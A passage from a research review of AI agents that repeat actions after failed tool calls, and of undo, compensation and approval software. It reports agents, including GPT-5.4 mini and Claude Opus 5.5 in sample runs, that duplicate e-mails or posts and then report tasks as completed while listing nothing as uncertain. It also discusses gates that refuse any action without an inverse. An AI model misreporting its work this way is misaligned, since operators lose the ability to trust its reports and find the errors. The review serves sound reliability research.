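| Liu and colleagues | 1,728 single decisions | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; GPT-5.4 | Different wordings of the same situation |
| Zhu and colleagues | 116 runs with models and 185 with scripts | gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash | Runs with and without a planner's advice |

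All four studies use simulated services, and the researchers chose which request would fail and how. The percentages therefore show what an agent does after a particular failure, not how often agents in real use duplicate an action. None of the four papers lists a journal or conference that has accepted it, and Zhu and colleagues cite the first two as preprints. Liu and colleagues used AI systems as stand-in reviewers, but acknowledge that this is not independent validation.

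### Failures that a check can settle

After a lost acknowledgement, the strongest models now reliably check whether the action went through. Of the nine models Li tested, the six Li counts as frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs with a lost acknowledgement, compared with 18% for two weaker models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of these totals because it completed only 87% of its runs. When the request had never executed, the agents completed 99% of the tasks and caused duplicates in 0.6% of runs, so they were not avoiding duplicates by refusing to act.

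An error 500, which can also come after a completed action, misled the models more often. The frontier models duplicated the action in 8% of these runs and the two weaker ones in 47%. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini sent an e-mail, got an error 500, sent the e-mail again and reported the task as completed, although both e-mails had gone out.

Checking before a retry can also fail to prevent a duplicate if the service's records are out of date. LIMBO's mail service takes up to two minutes to list a sent message. When an acknowledgement was lost and agents checked before resending, they caused duplicates in 13.4% of runs on services with such a lag and in 0.8% on services without one.

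Every LIMBO task ended with a sentence asking the agent to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% across six models after failures where a check could show whether the action had gone through. The rate rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the frontier models. An operator who writes only "bill these customers" should probably expect rates closer to those without the sentence.

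An agent can check whether a failed request took effect only if it learns of the failure. Many programs resend a failed request automatically, before the model sees any error. When Li added software that resent failed requests up to three times, the share of tasks completed without duplicates fell from 72% to 50%.

Sah and colleagues used a similar method, naive retry, as their baseline, which repeats a failed call up to three times. They also tested calls that carry keys, and their own system, which keeps a local log of the agent's actions. Across the three methods, agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs. After a lost acknowledgement, they recovered in 46.7% of the tasks they could do normally.

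Naive retry recovered in 42.8% of those tasks and caused duplicates in 53.3% of all faulty runs. The local log did little better, at 43.9% and 51.7% respectively, because it can't show whether the provider carried out a request.

These results come from two small open models with 8 and 3 billion parameters, so Sah and colleagues repeated the experiment with two commercial ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 80.7% of normal runs and GLM-5.2 in 77.7%. With naive retry, Gemini recovered in only 21.1% of the tasks it could do normally and GLM in 21.9%, both lower rates than those of the small models. Gemini caused duplicates in 65.6% of the faulty runs.

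In LIMBO, where the model decided whether to resend, Gemini 3.8 Flash caused duplicates in only 14% of the runs where a check could settle whether the first attempt had worked. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But automatic resending probably explains much of the gap, because it leaves the model little chance to check first.

Resending a request is harmless if the provider never received the first one. Sah and colleagues also tested faults that occurred before the provider had changed anything. In these tests, naive retry with the same commercial models recovered in 78.4% of cases and caused no duplicates in tasks that the agent could do normally.

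Requests that stopped halfway were the hardest to recover. On four workflows with several parts, naive retry, keys and the local log never recovered. A method that checks before retrying recovered in 25.9% of runs, all in the workflow that moves a cloud service to a new version. There the check showed that the new version already existed, so the agent could go on to switch the traffic over. In another workflow, the interrupted command had left behind a lock file that blocked the next attempt, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it, even if it knew the file was the problem.

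### Failures that a check cannot settle

To simulate a late commit, LIMBO executes the request 90 seconds after the agent sends it. The six frontier models Li tested duplicated the action in 56% of these runs, but almost never after a lost acknowledgement. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find its own, and published again. The first post then appeared as well, and the agent reported the task as completed.

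Agents that waited before resending did no better. All 123 that waited at least a minute caused a duplicate. Almost all of them were using services whose records lag, and they waited for the length of the lag, counted from the error. For example, if the lag is two minutes, an e-mail sent at second 90 may not appear in the sent folder until second 210. An agent that got a timeout before second 90 and waited two minutes would check before second 210, find nothing and resend the e-mail.

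After double deliveries, 74% of the frontier models' runs ended with duplicates. The rate was 74% or 75% for eight of the nine models, probably because it depends on how many of the test's services protect against repeats and very little on the agent.

Li used a statistical model to predict whether a run would contain a duplicate, based on the language model, the kind of failure and the tool contract. The tool contract is what the service guarantees, such as whether it accepts a key and whether its records are current. Li then divided the statistical model's explanatory power among the three factors to estimate how much each contributed.

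| Factor | Share when a check can settle the outcome | Share when it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Kind of failure | 18% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of the variation that the statistical model explains, which is only part of the total. They also depend on which AI models and services Li included, so the AI model would account for a smaller share in a test with nine equally strong ones. Li had planned a single analysis of all failures, in which the AI model accounted for 9% and the contract for 36%, and added the split later.

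The choice of agent program had almost no effect on how often duplicates occurred. With the same models, the three ready-made programs produced duplicates in 27% to 30% of runs, and the simple loop did so in 26%.

Agents duplicated fewer requests on services that offered no way to check whether an action had taken effect. After failures in which the action had taken effect or would do so later, the frontier models duplicated 13% of requests to these services, compared with 28% for services with up-to-date records and 31% for services with lagging ones. Agents usually trusted the records when they had them, but without records they asked the test's simulated human operator in 87% of cases.

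### Whether better models remove the problem

The per-model results from LIMBO suggest that better models remove part of the problem. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first column covers lost acknowledgements, misleading errors and half-finished batches.

| Model | A check can settle the outcome | Late commit | Double delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
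| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% (13–42) | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% (30–63) | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% (48–79) | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% (51–82) | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% (42–75) | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% (55–85) | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% (52–83) | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% (54–84) | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% (66–93) | 85% |

The top four models have nearly solved failures that a check can settle, at least on short tasks with an explicit instruction to act once. OpenAI's larger models also show some progress on late commits. GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated 65% of them, GPT-6 Sol 46% and GPT-6 Astra 25%. The intervals are wide, but those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra don't overlap. General capability does not seem to be enough, however, since Claude Opus 5.5 made no mistakes in the first column and still duplicated 68% of late commits.

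Li proved that an agent without a key can do better only by holding back, and GPT-6 Astra did not overcome this limit. In one run of the same LinkedIn task, it checked the list, found nothing and asked the human operator instead of publishing again, and only one post appeared. Across all models, agents that never resent the request produced duplicates in 1% of 84 late-commit runs.

Asking the operator works well in LIMBO partly because the operator can see whether each seemingly failed request took effect and answers truthfully after 15 simulated minutes, long after the late request has arrived. A real employee may see only the same incomplete list as the agent, and some requests take longer than 15 minutes. Asking also takes staff time for every uncertain request, including those that simply failed.

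Safety software can reduce this kind of caution. Li tested a "guard" program that checks the records before allowing a retry and tells the model about this check. In runs with late commits, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator 3% of the time with the guard, compared with 12% without it, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The model apparently relied on the guard's check, which could not detect the delayed request either.

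The test format also matters. In a single-decision test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 cases, which avoids duplicates. In LIMBO, which allows up to 40 tool calls to finish a job, the model of the same name duplicated 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings differ, but an agent that declines to act at first may still resend the request a few steps later.

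Even a perfectly cautious model would not help with double delivery, because there is no sign that anything went wrong. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were both at 74% in that case.

### What happens when every service accepts keys

In LIMBO's normal setting, only billing and one of the four social platforms accept idempotency keys. Li reran part of the experiment, with four models, after extending key support to every request that would otherwise repeat. The agents attached a key in 98% of the runs with a fault, though nobody told them to. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% for late commits and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. Agents resent a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and no duplicate followed. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first request or changed it for the retry.

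Li also compared keys with waiting. When every late request arrived after exactly 90 seconds, an agent program that waited two minutes before checking completed 99% of tasks without duplicates. When Li varied the delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a program that waited an hour completed only 84% of tasks without duplicates, and the average run took about 50 minutes. With keys on every service and the guard program attaching them, 94% of runs had no duplicate, and the average run took a minute and a half.

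In tests by Sah and colleagues, agents attached a key to every call that changed something, but only three of the 12 test services kept track of keys. On those three, the small models recovered every time and caused no duplicates. Keys raised recovery from 40% to 100% for a subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer. Recovery when renewing a customer's service contract was 0% with or without a key, because the service treated each repeat as a new order.

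Keys raised recovery by an average of about 11 percentage points across all 12 services, from 42.8% to 53.5% (95% interval: 0 to 24 points). The interval is wide because the study has only 12 workflows, and running each one many times doesn't add new kinds of task.

Sah and colleagues then made all 12 services recognise keys and tested the two commercial models again. Recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates in 960 faulty runs. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 happened before the agent had called any tool, because the model's service returned an error or an unusable answer. In the other four, a service correctly suppressed the repeat, but the model then produced an invalid next step.

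Two teams with different tasks and mostly different models reached the same result, which makes it the best-supported finding of the four studies. But both teams built key systems that always work, and neither tested what happens when a key expires.

A model can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave models the original key, said that repeating the request with it was safe, and in some versions added one line with a second key that gave no protection. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's choices in 40 decisions per version.

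| Description of the extra key | Used the valid key | Retried with the extra key | Left the outcome unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

The rules and the valid key were the same every time. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the valid key in all 40 decisions for every version. In a repeat test on Luna with three new phrases of each type, the model used the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions when the phrase contained "recovery key", and in 113 of 120 when the phrase was neutral, such as "another key string".

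Telling Luna that the extra key was unrelated prevented duplicates, but also led it to give up on many requests it could have repeated safely. Counting only duplicates would make that description look as good as "Alternative key string", which left only one request unresolved.

The result comes from one model with its reasoning switched off, four software tasks and phrases the researchers picked. Luna's trouble with the extra key could still matter in practice, because an agent reading a long log may come across keys from several operations. Having the surrounding program assign the keys, as Li suggests, would avoid this problem.

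Models also need to know the limits of a lookup. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues offered no key and did not explain that the lookup might be out of date. GPT-5.6 Terra retried in 358 of 384 decisions and GPT-5.4 in 290. Listing "retry" first made both models choose it 17 to 27 percentage points less often. The researchers don't count these retries as errors, since the prompt never stated the rules, but each would have caused a duplicate if the original request had still been running or had already succeeded.

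### When the outcome has to stay unknown

Agents rarely tell their operators about duplicates. In the main part of LIMBO, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed. In 80%, it also listed no action as uncertain, although the reporting tool asked for such a list. A company that relied on these reports would find most of the duplicates only by comparing its records with the provider's, or when customers complained.

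Zhu and colleagues built their system to separate what has happened from what the evidence can establish. After a timeout, it lists every situation consistent with the evidence, for example that an invoice exists, that the request failed, or that the request is still on its way. It then applies two rules:

- It blocks an action if that action could cause a new violation, such as a duplicate, in any of the listed situations, however unlikely.
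- It certifies a task as complete only if the goal has been met in all of them and would still hold after any delayed requests had taken effect.

The first experiment ran scripts without a language model on 37 simulated cases. Four strategies, from simple rules to a planner that looks several steps ahead, each completed and certified 28 cases. In two more cases, the action took effect but the system did not certify it. In one, the service offered no lookup, so the evidence could not rule out that the request had failed. In the other, the action took effect after its authorisation had expired. The system records handing the task to a person as a separate result, not as completion.

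In a further test, two small language models running on a local computer each faced 29 cases twice, once with only the evidence and once with the planner's recommended next action as well. The models completed and certified 9 of 58 runs with the evidence alone and 30 of 58 with the advice. Whenever a model succeeded without the advice, it also succeeded with it. The safety program blocked 317 unsafe proposals without the advice and 123 with it, and wrong claims that the task was complete fell from 218 to 76. These totals include repeats, since an agent could make the same wrong proposal several times in one run.

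The comparison shows that the advice helped these two models, but it does not show that the planning behind the advice mattered. Simple rules had completed as many cases as the planner, so advice from simple rules might have worked equally well, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it. The scripts alone also completed a larger share of cases (28 of 37, or 76%) than the models did with advice (52%), though on a slightly larger set. The researchers had used the same types of task while developing the system.

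The researchers also gave the system a complete list of the ways each simulated service might behave, including how long a delayed request could take. A real operator would rarely have this information. The billing company has no such list for its payment company, and if the real behaviour is missing from the list, the system could certify a task wrongly.

Even with that information, the system left three of the 37 cases open. In those cases, the service had no lookup and nothing else could show whether the request had gone through, so none of the four strategies certified them as complete.

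## Experiments on software that gives agents an undo

In 2024 Shishir Patil and colleagues proposed GoEX, an early design for software that runs an agent's tool calls and includes a way to undo them. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues note in *Atomix* (2026) that GoEX offers undo only where the tools support it.

Several teams have since built software of this kind and tested it by making some of the agent's steps fail. In the retry experiments, the agent could not see the outcome of its requests. In most of the tests below, the software has a record of the steps that succeeded and must reverse them because a later step failed.

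The builders argue that undo belongs in the software around the model. Perera and colleagues argue that every failed attempt adds to the text the model has to read, which makes a mistake during recovery more likely, and that a fixed program working from a log is more predictable. *Parallax* (2026), a security design for agents, makes a similar case for stored data. Its software takes a snapshot before every destructive action, such as overwriting a file, and can restore it. For e-mails and other outside effects, the design relies on a person's approval beforehand.

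### Compensations planned in advance

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the saga, with its pairs of steps and compensations, to groups of agents. Their design example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of 5,000 dollars:

1. A language model drafts itineraries, and the traveller picks one.
2. The system turns the itinerary into five bookings (a flight, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and the return flight) and pairs each with a cancellation.
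3. It makes the bookings in order. For each one it logs the inputs, the result, the model's reasons and the other bookings it depends on.
4. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones in reverse order. The model replans the affected part of the trip, and the traveller approves the new plan.

According to Perera and colleagues, SagaLLM relies on a language model to write the program that carries out the plan, and to find the compensation for each step and its inputs. A mistake by the model can therefore affect the recovery as well as the plan.

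Chang and Geng say that a failed task ends in a "coherently compensated return" to the original state. In their example, though, the airline may keep a cancellation fee, so the traveller may not return to the original state.

The SagaLLM experiments compare the system with four language models working alone on four scheduling problems, two about a family's Thanksgiving dinner and two about guests travelling to a wedding. None of the problems involves bookings. In one wedding problem, a traffic accident at 1:00 p.m. triples all travel times to and from the airport. By then a guest, Pat, has already driven to the airport and picked up two friends. The model DeepSeek R1 responded with a new schedule in which Pat sets off for the airport at 1:05. It had planned as if Pat's drive had not happened, much as an agent does after a restart from an old checkpoint.

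SagaLLM avoids this error by keeping a log of completed actions that a new plan cannot change. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also call GPT-o1's schedule feasible, and that schedule gets everyone to the wedding 20 minutes before the photographs. They describe SagaLLM's abilities with labels such as "Full" and "Guaranteed" and give no success rates.

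In these tests, a planned errand could always be undone by deleting it from a timetable. Errands that somebody had already run could not be undone, so SagaLLM planned around them. The tests are evidence that an outside log helps a model keep track of the past, but not that the cancellations would work with a real airline.

### Undoing repairs to cloud systems

STRATUS, developed by IBM and partners, is for agents that repair faults in cloud systems, where a wrong repair can make an outage worse. According to *POLAR*, STRATUS splits a repair into short transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. An "undo agent" keeps a stack of the actions carried out so far. The system then rates the fault's severity as a single number and keeps or reverses the transaction accordingly. The builders call this rule transactional non-regression, meaning that an attempted repair should not leave the system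 worse off.

Suppose an agent lowers a service's memory limit and then redirects traffic to it, and errors rise. The undo agent reverses the latest action first, so it sends the traffic back and then restores the old memory limit. Both actions are easy to reverse because the operator controls the settings, but users whose requests failed in the meantime still experienced an outage.

The severity score can detect an action that completed without error but made matters worse, whereas a saga compensates only when a step fails. The billing company could have used a similar score, such as the gap between the average bill and last month's average. That might have stopped the agent after the first few wrong bills.

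*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, lists rolling back agents' actions among several recommended practices. It finds that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Compensations found through a log

Perera and colleagues let the agent choose its steps as it goes and build the recovery afterwards from RAC's log of tool calls. To reverse a call, RAC needs two pieces of information, namely which tool reverses it and what to enter there. To cancel a flight, for example, it needs the confirmation number that the booking returned. It looks in three places, in this order:

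1. The settings of the agent, where its developer can declare pairs such as "book flight" and "cancel flight".
2. The description of the tool itself. Many agents discover tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for such descriptions. Perera and colleagues add a field in which the tool's developer names the reversing tool once, for every agent that uses it.
3. A language model, which RAC asks to find a suitable tool and its inputs.

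Once retries and alternatives have failed, RAC reverses all completed calls, starting with those that depend on others, and writes a report of what happened into the agent's memory. In one example, an agent has to change a flight and a hotel and then charge a change fee. If the hotel change fails, RAC restores the original flight, and the model can read in the report that it should not charge the fee. If a reversal fails, RAC stops and sends the user an error.

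Perera and colleagues tested RAC on simulated customer service and on scheduling tasks, including the wedding and the Thanksgiving dinner. The table gives the average time and the number of tokens, the small units of text that model providers bill by, for the scheduling tasks. The plain agent has no undo software and no special instructions.

| Task | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
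| Wedding | 17 s, 11,000 tokens | 646 s, 250,000 tokens | 15 s, 10,000 tokens |
| Thanksgiving dinner | 17 s, 6,000 | 579 s, 238,000 | 15 s, 9,000 |
| Wedding with traffic accident | 17 s, 6,000 | 463 s, 56,000 | 32 s, 33,000 |
| Dinner with delayed flight | 28 s, 24,000 | 106 s, 52,000 | 14 s, 9,000 |
| Jobs on three machines | 14 s, 3,000 | 302 s, 67,000 | 20 s, 12,000 |

RAC was 8 to 43 times faster than SagaLLM and used 1.7 to 26 times fewer tokens. Perera and colleagues summarise the gain more cautiously as "1.5-8X or more", but in their conference abstract they give it as 10 times or more.

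We can learn little about undo from these gains. The plain agent solved all five tasks in every run, usually about as fast as RAC, and RAC reported compensations in only one task. Most of the difference comes from SagaLLM, which plans for many possible failures in advance and replans when something unexpected happens. The SagaLLM in the comparison was a repaired copy, because the published code failed when Perera and colleagues ran it and its authors did not answer their letter.

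In the customer service tests, RAC succeeded in 97% to 100% of tasks and SagaLLM did about as well, while the plain agent succeeded in 45% to 90%. Handing the customer to a human counted as success if it left no side effects. In the telecom tests, RAC finished 99% of the tasks itself and SagaLLM 2%, which probably explains why RAC took almost twice as long there.

Three further tasks contain failures that the instructions do not mention. In the first, machines break down temporarily, so retrying is enough. In the second, they break down permanently, and the agent has to give up cleanly. In the third, the agent books flights for three people, but the last booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the first two. Each cell below gives the number of successful runs out of three, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with the more advanced GPT-5.4.

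| Task | Plain agent | Agent told to recover from failures | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Permanent breakdown | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Group booking | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The first two rows support the builders' claims, since RAC succeeded every time with both models. Simpler approaches gave some of the same benefit. Written instructions were enough for temporary breakdowns, and GPT-5.4 handled the permanent ones without any help.

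Only the group booking requires undoing steps that have succeeded. On that task, RAC did better than any other system with Gemini, but no system succeeded with GPT-5.4. Perera and colleagues attribute the GPT-5.4 failures to the model's hallucinations and say that firm conclusions need more results. Each cell covers only three runs, and the paper gives inconsistent results for RAC with Gemini on the Thanksgiving dinner, with three successes out of three in one table and one out of three in another.

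Software can also undo too much. In an extra test without limits on time or cost, SagaLLM responded to the permanent breakdown with ten rounds of replanning. It used 5 million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. These do no harm in a simulation, but in real use each one would be a request to an outside company, such as a courier or an airline.

All the systems in these tests had the same tools, including the ones for reversing actions, and Perera and colleagues wrote the tools for the scheduling tasks themselves. RAC assumes that a tool without a known reversal has no side effects, and the tests therefore don't show how often that assumption is wrong. Perera and colleagues chose it because the alternative, stopping with an error, would block harmless actions that no tool can undo, such as printing a line of text. They suggest asking the user or a model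 to decide, but leave this to future work.

A lost acknowledgement could cause a similar gap. RAC's log marks a call as failed if it returned an error, and its rollback covers completed calls. If an airline made a booking but the confirmation was lost, RAC would probably leave that booking in place. The local log that Sah and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

### Holding back what cannot be reversed

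Atomix, the system built by Mohammadi and colleagues, treats an action without an inverse as something to delay. Developers put each tool into one of three main classes:

- **Reversible.** Atomix carries out bookings and database changes at once and compensates for them if the task fails.
- **Bufferable.** It stores changes to local files or working memory and applies them when the task succeeds.
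- **Irreversible.** It holds e-mails, money transfers and physical actions back until the task has succeeded.

Mohammadi and colleagues explain this with an agent that books a holiday:

1. The agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a car, and the providers confirm immediately.
2. The agent sends a confirmation e-mail. Atomix keeps it and tells the agent that the message is in a queue.
3. When the agent has finished, the surrounding program closes the transaction, so that the agent can't add any more steps.
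4. Atomix checks that no earlier work on the same reservations is still in progress, for example by another agent.
5. If everything is clear, Atomix sends the e-mail. If the flight booking has failed, it cancels the other reservations in reverse order and deletes the e-mail.

This resembles the old rule of output commit, which holds an output back until it is safe to release. The check in step 4 is for agents that work at the same time. In a test where four agents tried to cancel and change the same order, about five conflicting changes per run got through without protection, and none did with Atomix.

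In the main test, GPT-4.1 handled customer service for a simulated shop. The researchers made a fixed share of tool calls go wrong before the action, after the action but before the reply, during a compensation, through a timeout, or through a duplicate delivery. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent finished the task and left no residue or duplicates.

In a separate test, the researchers set up tasks that had to be abandoned after the agent tried to send an e-mail. They used a real mail connection and five reasons for abandoning the task, with 100 attempts for each. The table shows both results. In the "try, then confirm" scheme, the software reserves an action with each tool, then confirms or cancels it.

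| Method | Clean success when 10% of calls fail | Clean success when 30% fail | E-mails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and running again | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Saga | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| Try, then confirm | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 500 |

Atomix succeeded in 17 of 30 runs (57%) and restoring a checkpoint succeeded in 16, which is no real difference. With no faults at all, Atomix succeeded in only 6 of 10 runs, so 57% is close to what the model could do anyway. In a larger test with 114 runs each, the two methods succeeded in 59% and 54% of runs, still too close to separate. Checkpoints did well here because the simulated shop runs inside the test program, where calls can be run again.

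The methods differ much more on e-mail. The saga sent the message immediately and could not retrieve it after four of the five kinds of failure. Restoring a checkpoint sent messages wrongly after tool failures and timeouts, because the rerun repeated the call. Atomix sent none of the 500 invalid e-mails and all 500 of the valid ones used as a control. "Try, then confirm" did equally well, but it needs about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

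The best result in these tests came from software outside the model, as the builders would expect, but the software achieved it by waiting to send e-mails, so it never had to undo one. The result also depended on developers labelling the tools correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the e-mail tool as reversible, Atomix wrongly sent 300 of the 500 messages. When they left out a tool's compensation in another test, Atomix raised an alert but failed to contain 35 irreversible effects in 200 trials.

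How well Atomix could undo actions depended on the test environment. For files, it saved the earlier contents and could restore them exactly. For browser tasks it had no general way to reverse an action, and for desktop programs it had one only in some cases. On the browser tasks with 30% faults, Atomix succeeded 57% of the time, against 53% for restoring a checkpoint. On the desktop tasks, both succeeded 37% of the time.

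As in a saga, outsiders can see a reversible action before the task ends. Compensations can also fail. When the researchers made 30% of them fail, 43 of 600 transactions left something behind, and Atomix reported all 43 as unresolved. In a separate set of 600 with this reporting switched off, it wrongly declared 36 transactions clean, so an operator would have no reason to look for what they left behind.

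Sagas are limited to one pivot, and Atomix runs into the same limit when a task has two irreversible actions. It releases them one after the other, so if the second keeps failing, the first has already gone out. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no software above the tools can avoid this, because most providers offer no way to commit two actions together. Atomix does record which action went through and which did not.

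Like sagas and idempotency keys, Atomix would not have caught the wrong bills, because it does not test whether an action makes sense. When Mohammadi and colleagues submitted 22 invalid changes, it committed all 22. Atomix allows an extra check just before the commit, and with a suitable check installed, it committed none of them. The billing company could have used such a check to compare each charge with the price list, but someone would have had to think of writing it.

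### Returning to an earlier point in the work

*AgentRewind* deals with agents that work alone for a long time on a computer and get stuck because of an early mistake. It saves a checkpoint before each decision by the model, containing the agent's memory and the files in its workspace. When the agent can't make progress, it can choose to rewind:

1. The agent gets a list of its checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each one.
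2. It chooses one and writes a note on what it has learned, such as an explanation that turned out to be wrong.
3. The software restores the files and the agent's memory to that point and adds the note.
4. The agent continues from there along a different route.

The note matters because a plain restore would also erase the reason for going back, and the agent might make the same mistake again.

The researchers put together 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had missed, and a run ended if it missed the same one five times in a row. Without rewinding, GPT-5.4 completed 62% of the tasks and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini 34%. AgentRewind had the highest success rate with both models, beating both restarts from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts and a safety program that reviewed each action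 in advance. With GPT-5.4, the safety program did markedly worse than no review.

AgentRewind can undo changes to files because it copies each file before the file changes. It cannot undo the effects of network requests or calls to outside services. When it restarts an agent from a checkpoint, it takes the results of earlier steps from its log, so it does not send their requests a second time. Ding and colleagues also recommend reusing logged results, because an agent that runs again may word a request slightly differently, and the provider will then treat it as new.

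As with any restored checkpoint, the agent may still repeat steps it took after the checkpoint. If it ordered a part in one of those steps, it may order it again unless its note mentions the first order. The tests could not reveal this problem because they scored the final state of the task environment, not what the agent had sent elsewhere. *L3M* has the same problem with its rewind and limits in advance what an agent may send.

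### Refusing actions that have no undo

A stricter version of the builders' idea is to block any action that the software could not reverse. *POLAR* describes such a gate for agents in simulated customer service. Its developers write a catalogue by hand of how each tool can be reversed. Before the agent changes anything, the software searches the catalogue for a sequence of tools that would reverse the change, and gives the sequence a score between 0 and 1:

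- An exact inverse scores up to 1, depending on how confident the author of the catalogue is.
- A compensation that loses something, such as a cancellation fee, scores less.
- An action with no inverse, or with an effect outside the system, scores 0.

A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks anything below 0.80. Under these rules, the billing agent could probably issue a refundable charge but could never send a receipt.

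The researchers tested the gate with six models in three simulated businesses, an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and scored how well the agents completed their tasks on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate raised the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. At the airline, it raised the scores of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18 points. At the shop, it lowered the scores of five of the six, and gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

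The score measures completed tasks, so it does not count the harm that the gate prevented. A refused cancellation may have been a mistake the customer would have regretted, or it may have been what the customer asked for. The researchers acknowledge they cannot rule out that the gate helped the weaker models simply by making them do less. The test does show that refusing every action without a good inverse can substantially reduce the number of tasks completed, particularly for agents that were already making fairly few mistakes.

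All these results come from simulations, test servers and files on the researchers' own machines. The Atomix test used a real mail connection, but it delivered to a recipient the researchers had set up. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* found only one study with production evidence for agent applications of any kind, excluding agents that operate clouds.

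## What usage data and surveys show about irreversible actions

Model providers' own traffic gives a partial picture of how often agents in ordinary use take irreversible actions, which the experiments on retries and undo can't measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API in late 2025 and early 2026. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve actions.

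The post gives these shares separately, so it is unclear how many of the irreversible calls involved a person. The 27% of calls without a person could include all of the 0.8% that were irreversible, or none of them.

### How the 0.8% came about

Anthropic's own model, Claude, made the judgements by reading each call together with the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the customers' data to check the results, so they tested the method on internal data where they could. When Claude found no person involved, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none, for instance because the agent was only moderating a message that somebody had written. Anthropic therefore treats its figures on human involvement as upper bounds.

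Irreversible calls are rare, so small labelling errors can distort the 0.8% figure. If Claude wrongly labelled one reversible call in 200 as irreversible, those errors alone would make up more than half of the 0.8%. Claude may also have missed irreversible calls, because it can't tell from a single call whether a backup exists or when a payment settles. If it counted card charges as reversible because refunds exist, the 0.8% leaves out many actions that a company can compensate for but not fully undo.

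The sample also counts calls rather than agents or tasks, so a coding agent that edits files 200 times contributes 200 calls, while a customer service agent that looks up an order and sends one e-mail contributes two. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. Anthropic could not link calls into whole tasks or tell real use from tests. It suspects that many of the riskiest calls came from security tests, and it can't determine whether the financial trades some agents ordered took place.

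### A calculation for 10,000 tool calls a day

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and get 1% of their irreversible actions wrong. Both figures are assumptions, and neither comes from Anthropic's data. At a rate of 0.8%, 80 of those calls are irreversible, so the agents would make 0.8 irreversible mistakes a day, or about one every 30 hours.

The share of irreversible calls depends heavily on what the agents do. If coding agents, which make up half the sample, made no irreversible calls, the other half would average 1.6%. The invented billing agent made 850 changes on its bad morning, and 400 of them were e-mailed receipts. If it also looked up two records for each customer, it made 1,650 calls, and 24% of them sent e-mails that could not be unsent.

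| Work the fleet does | Irreversible share | Irreversible calls a day | Mistakes a day at 1% | Mistakes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as Anthropic's sample | 0.8% | 80 | 0.8 | 292 |
| Same sample without coding, if coding had no irreversible calls | 1.6% | 160 | 1.6 | 584 |
| Billing, as in the invented case | 24% | 2,400 | 24 | 8,760 |

Mistakes can happen in batches even if they average 0.8 a day. The billing agent sent 400 wrong receipts because of one wrong price. A fleet that gets everything right for 99 days and then gets all 80 irreversible calls wrong on the hundredth has the same 1% error rate, but its mistakes are much harder to clean up than if they were spread out.

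### Approval before the action

Since nobody can reverse these actions, the usual substitute is to ask a person to approve them first. Unlike undo, approval works for an e-mail as well as for a database row, doesn't need the provider's cooperation, and doesn't require anyone to work out a reversing sequence in advance. The person may also know something that the agent doesn't, such as the correct price.

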